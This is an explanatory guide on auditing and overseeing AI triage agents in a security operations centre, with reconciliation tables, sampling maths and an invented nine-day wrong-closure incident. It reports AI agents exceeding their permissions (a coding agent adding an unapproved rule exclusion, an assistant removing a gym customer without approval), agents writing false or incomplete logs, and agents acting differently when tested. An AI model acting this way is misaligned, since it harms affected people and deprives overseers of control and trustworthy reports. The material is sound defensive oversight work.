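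The authority line shows who authorized the agent's action, which the agent's account name alone doesn't show. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of delegation, from the original request to the agent that acted. The architecture also has each system report whether it carried out the decision, which is why the last line above comes from the ticket system. If anyone marks an output "verified", the record should show who verified it, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the AI, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) advises.

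*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests also logging the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. These logs can help an engineer trace a fault, but they can't confirm a verdict because the reasoning is also AI output.

The order of logging and acting also matters, because an agent that acts first may crash before it logs the action, leaving no record when somebody needs one. *Janus* (2026) therefore holds each action until the record of the decision is safely stored. A logging outage would then also block urgent containment, so a SOC that adopts this rule needs a second place to store records.

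### Records that the agent doesn't write

An agent's own log is a poor basis for checking the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. SWE-agent, a widely used framework, rejected replies in which the model sent several commands at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Such rejections left gaps that nobody reading the records could have detected in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

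A cryptographic seal reveals later edits to a record, but not whether the record was false when it was written. When an agent's software was made to write false records as it ran, the seal still passed its check in all 28 runs. Careful reading didn't help much either. Panels of three people found 37% of the alterations in 115 records with one alteration each, and wrongly flagged 10% of the intact records. One AI reader found 85% of the alterations but wrongly flagged 42% of the intact records.

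Comparing each record with a second log kept outside the agent's software worked far better. In the strictest test, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 intact records. The second log was recorded in a sandbox that all the agent's traffic had to pass through, and few company networks are set up that way.

Most companies already have some logs that are separate from the AI's own. The ticket system records closures, the sign-in service records account changes, and a private registry records package downloads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and running agents where they can't write to those logs. Bugal also advised PCQuest's readers to send logs to storage where nobody can alter them, in near real time for critical systems.

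### Matching changes to approvals

Reconciliation compares what is in force with what somebody approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends checking both for changes without an approval and for approvals without a change, because these are different faults.

| What is in force | Source | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rules and exclusions | Rule engine | An approval of that exact version |
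| Closed alerts | Ticket system | An analyst's approval, or an auto-close permission that covered this class at that time |
| Package versions | Lockfiles and registry downloads | An approved package and a version that passed its checks |
| Account changes | Sign-in service | An approved request that names the account |

Anything unmatched is a possible bypass until somebody explains it.

An approval has to cover the details that determine an action's effect. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, company policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attached file before an agent sends a document outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the separate authorization server has no approval for that recipient and file, so the email breaks the policy despite the click. Similarly, permission to exclude one backup server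 from a rule in a SOC doesn't cover excluding the whole network it sits on.

Suppose a company compares its detection rules with its approvals and finds that 409 of the 412 rules in force match an approval exactly. The other three need an explanation, and so does an approved rule that isn't running.

| Unmatched item | What the team finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The mail-forwarding rule has an exclusion that the approved version lacks | A coding agent's account added it 15 minutes after the approval | Bypass: restore the approved version and search the logs for what the rule missed |
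| A rule for failed logins has no approval | An engineer wrote it in 2023, before the company recorded approvals | No AI involved: review it and record an approval |
| A rule for new administrator accounts has no approval | The approval system lost that hour's records in a migration | Undecided: have somebody review the rule, and report the lost records separately |
| An approved rule for new login methods isn't running | The deployment failed and nobody noticed | Missing coverage: deploy the rule and search past logs with it |

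Zhao argues that a missing record shouldn't be called a violation, because it doesn't prove that nobody gave approval. It shouldn't count as a pass either, so the conclusion "undecided" is important.

Shared accounts produce many undecided cases. In another part of Zhao's example, the mail gateway shows four emails from the account the agent uses, but the agent's log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the agent had its own account, the team could at least rule out the last explanation.

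### Signs that reviewers aren't checking

Reconciliation can find a missing approval but not a careless one. The approval records can offer some clues, though each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | Twenty alerts had the same cause, and the analyst investigated it once | Look for one longer investigation just before the quick approvals |
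| Near-total agreement with the AI | The AI is nearly always right | Add some wrong verdicts with known answers |
| Many approvals at the end of a shift | The analyst checked cases all day and submitted them together | Look for evidence opened earlier in the shift |
| Evidence links never opened | The analyst reads the logs in another program | Look for the analyst's searches in that program |

Whether an unbroken run of approvals is suspicious depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an analyst has approved 400 verdicts in a row. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the analyst catches half of its errors, each verdict has a 1% chance of rejection. The chance of 400 approvals without a rejection is then 0.99^400, or about 1.8%, so the analyst probably catches fewer than half of the errors. If the AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time, that chance rises to 82%, and the run is almost no evidence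 of poor checking.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose using approval times, edit rates and rejection rates to judge how autonomous an agent is in practice. If people approve an agent's actions reflexively, it would count as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard, even if its settings require approval for every action. A SOC can similarly treat reflexive approvals like auto-close, with the same sampling and limits.

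Nobody knows yet where to set the thresholds. Hsu and colleagues say it is still unclear which log patterns indicate careful review and how the standard should vary between fields. They also call for safeguards against using the figures to punish people. An analyst who hears that managers count seconds can wait half a minute before clicking, which makes the record look better without improving the review.

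When most of a shift shows the same signs, workload is a more likely cause than carelessness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending tired reviewers fewer requests can stop more bad actions than sending them everything.

### How many closed alerts to recheck

A team can also recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If a share p of them are real attacks, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is:

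1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of closed alerts are attacks, a random sample of 100 has only a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. A team that rechecks 100 alerts a month and finds no attacks has therefore learned very little about whether it is missing any. A sample of 3,000 raises the chance to 95%.

The same formula gives an upper limit when a sample contains no attacks. The limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that would leave the sample empty 5% of the time:

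(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

That review also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and the same question applies to alerts. If the people who recheck alerts recognize only half of the attacks, the limit doubles to 6/n.

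When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, lawyers may use a similar method called an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a court that found such a test reasonable and proportional. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, reviewers read 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find five relevant ones. At 95% confidence, the full 100,000 could contain from about 400 to 3,000 relevant documents.

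Lawyers in that example have 30,000 relevant documents, so 3,000 missed ones would be about 9% of the total. A SOC could miss a much larger share. Suppose it closes 100,000 alerts in a month and escalates 50 real attacks. It rechecks 3,000 of the closed alerts and finds no attacks, but the closed alerts may still include up to about 100. If there were 100, the SOC missed two-thirds of the attacks that raised an alert. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also recommends sampling documents that people have reviewed, because people make mistakes too. The equivalent for a SOC is to sample alerts that the AI escalated and an analyst then closed.

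#### Giving costly alerts more of the sample

A random sample may include very few of the alerts that matter most. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 closed alerts involve administrator accounts. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of these, and if none are attacks, the upper limit on the attack rate for administrator alerts is 10%. If the team instead samples 300 administrator alerts and 2,700 others, and again finds no attacks, the limit for administrator alerts falls to about 1%, while the limit for the rest rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

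The team then has to weight the results by the size of each class. Suppose it finds three attacks among the 300 administrator alerts it sampled and none among the others. That suggests about ten attacks among all 1,000 administrator alerts, and so about ten in all 100,000 alerts, or 0.01%. Dividing 3 by the 3,000 alerts sampled would overstate the rate as 0.1%.

The team can also pick out suspicious cases, such as alerts the AI closed after a failed search or in the first days after a model change. The team should count these separately because they help find errors but can't show how common errors are.

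#### Who should judge the sample

Having the same AI recheck the sample proves little, because it may repeat its mistakes. Of the 26 attacks that all five methods missed in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 20 came from one type of website scan, so the model's mistakes weren't random. If an AI repeats 90% of its mistakes when it sees the same alerts again, the chance of finding an attack in the sample of 3,000 falls from 95% to 26%, and the recheck will usually find no errors.

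A person should therefore judge each sampled alert from the original logs, without seeing the AI's verdict. At five minutes each, 3,000 alerts take 250 hours. For a false-omission rate of 0.004%, as in the earlier example based on the supercomputing center, the sample would need about 75,000 alerts. No SOC has time to review that many. At realistic base rates, sampling therefore mostly finds frequent errors, and the team needs another way to measure missed attacks.

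### Planting cases with known answers

Seeded tests make up for the shortage of real attacks by planting test cases. Testers can put a realistic attack in the AI's queue to see whether the AI catches it, or attach a wrong AI verdict to a known attack to see whether reviewers reject the verdict.

The best source of test cases is the company's own past incidents, with new names, times and addresses. Replaying the events into the logs is better than writing an alert by hand because it tests the detection rule, the agent's searches and the ticket system together. To create wrong verdicts, Bono paired each malicious email with the explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless one. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a real one. He then checked that no detail in the explanation obviously contradicted the email.

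How often to test depends on what the team wants to know. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Showing that the AI misses fewer than 5% of attacks would take 60 planted attacks, or twelve weeks at five a week. The team should also run a batch of tests on the day of any change to the model, instructions or log formats.

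A test shouldn't lead anyone to disconnect a real server. Several precautions help:

- The events involve accounts and machines that the company keeps for this purpose.
- Two people who aren't on shift hold the list of tests, and the duty manager can reach them at any hour.
- A program blocks any response to a listed test before it takes effect, as Hsu and colleagues propose.
- The analyst learns that it was a test as soon as they escalate the alert or reject the verdict.
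- Testing stops during a real incident.
- Afterward, the team removes the tests from the alert history, so that agents don't learn from them and nobody counts them as attacks.

#### Why recognizable tests mislead

If every planted alert involves an account called `test-07` and arrives on Monday at 10:00, analysts will soon catch all of them and still miss real attacks. An agent may notice these clues too, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can change their behavior during evaluation. Test accounts therefore need ordinary names, a history of sign-ins and some normal email.

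The team can check whether its test alerts look real by mixing ten of them with ten real alerts and asking an analyst who didn't write them to pick out the fakes. Dai and colleagues used a stricter version for the altered records in their study. They showed a strong AI model each original beside its altered copy, and accepted the alterations only once the model did no better than chance at picking out the copies, which took five rounds of repairs.

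Even good tests may overstate how well reviewers perform. In a queue where real attacks are very rare, planted ones can easily outnumber them, and people look harder when they expect to find something. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether results from such tests predict how reviewers handle unusual cases in real work.

### What to do after finding a bypass

The steps below apply to any of the three workflows.

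1. Stop the route. Take away the permission that let the output through and send new cases to people. Leave existing containment in place until somebody has looked at it, since some of it may be holding back a real attacker.
2. Preserve the records. Suspend automatic deletion of logs and save the agent's settings, instructions and memory before anyone resets it.
3. Find every output that used the route since the last date on which the team knows it worked.
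4. Recheck the outputs in order of the harm they could have done.
5. Reverse the effects, including those on later decisions.
6. Tell the people affected.
7. Restore automation only when it meets conditions that the team has written down.

The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* similarly calls for ways to halt agents quickly, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state, while keeping tools, logs and data secure.

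An agent's actions can be hard to reverse because they may have affected somebody who had nothing to do with the task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. Somebody at the gym would have to find out about the removal before restoring that customer's place.

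### Nine days of wrong closures

In this invented case, a company lets a triage agent close alerts about unusual sign-ins. The agent handles 200 a day and normally closes 60% of them. On October 6, the vendor replaces the model behind it. The new model uses an outdated field name when it searches the mail log, so the search fails. The agent then reports "no mail activity found" and closes the alert.

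The team runs seeded tests every two weeks. On the morning of October 15, the agent closes a planted alert about a hijacked mailbox. At 10:50, the shift lead withdraws the agent's permission to close alerts. This gives analysts about 120 extra alerts a day, or ten hours of work at five minutes each.

The agent had been closing 70% of alerts since the update, which was an earlier warning sign. With 200 alerts a day, chance alone rarely moves that share by more than seven percentage points, so an alarm on it could have gone off within a day or two.

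#### Working out which closures to recheck

The agent last passed a seeded test on October 1, so the team starts its search from that date. The vendor announced the new model on October 7, but the company's own records show the new build in use from the morning of October 6. If the records hadn't included the build, the team would have had to recheck two weeks of closures or trust the vendor's date and miss a day of them.

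Over the nine days, the agent closed 1,260 of 1,800 alerts. All of them are suspect, not only the increase over the usual 60%. In 340 cases, the records show a rejected mail search. An ordinary program repeats those searches with the right field name:

| Result of the repeated search | Closures | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Mail activity meets the conditions for closing | 309 | Stay closed |
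| Mail activity breaks at least one condition | 25 | Analysts recheck them, starting with the accounts that could do the most damage |
| The company has already deleted the log | 6 | End all sessions on these accounts and ask the owners to sign in again |

Preserving records comes so early because logs can expire, as the six missing ones did. The mail system deletes detailed logs after nine days, and the team would have lost the logs for nearly 40 more closures with each further day of delay.

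The other 920 closures didn't involve a rejected search, but the new model may have other faults. The team runs those alerts through the previous build, which the vendor still offers. That build escalates 20 of them, and analysts find all 20 harmless. They then recheck a random 300 of the remaining 900 and find no attacks, so by the rule of three those 900 closures could still include up to about nine attacks. The team includes that figure in its report.

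#### Undoing the damage

Two of the 25 rechecked alerts were real attacks. In one, the attacker's session had expired without any sign of use. In the other, an intruder had been forwarding a purchasing manager's mail to an outside address since October 9, and had used it to send the company a fake invoice for €18,400. The team ends the intruder's sessions, turns off the forwarding and asks the bank to recall the payment, but it can't get back the six days of email already forwarded.

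The agent's closures also affected later decisions and reports. On October 13, an engineer excluded a hosting provider's addresses from the traveler rule because the agent had closed every recent alert about them. The team removes the exclusion and runs the rule over the logs since that date. It also corrects a weekly report to executives that listed no account takeovers. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) argues for recording which decisions depend on which facts, so that when a fact turns out to be wrong, a team can cancel the decisions that relied on it and keep the rest. Here, the exclusion would probably still be in place if the engineer's change request hadn't happened to mention the closures.

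The company tells the purchasing manager, the supplier named on the invoice and the people whose personal data was in the forwarded mail. Its lawyers check its reporting duties on the first day, because EU data protection law can require a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach.

#### Conditions for switching it back on

Returning to the previous build would be the quickest fix, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping versions for this purpose. But the vendor plans to withdraw that build in December, so the team has to qualify the new one. Under the approach of Hsu and colleagues, a model change that could alter tested behavior ordinarily voids the earlier assurance, which means that years of good results with the old model don't count. The company will let the agent close alerts again when:

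- an ordinary program decides whether each search succeeded, and a rejected search always sends the alert to an analyst
- the new build has replayed 60 varied attacks without a miss
- it has run silently beside analysts for two weeks, and somebody has explained every disagreement
- any change of model build automatically suspends auto-close until the agent passes a new set of seeded tests
- an alarm goes off when the share of closed alerts moves by more than seven points in a day.

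The SOC manager signs off on each condition and links to the evidence. The agent first resumes handling alerts for ordinary staff accounts. Analysts keep handling those for purchasing and finance accounts for at least another three months, because the company has just seen how much harm one missed alert there can do.
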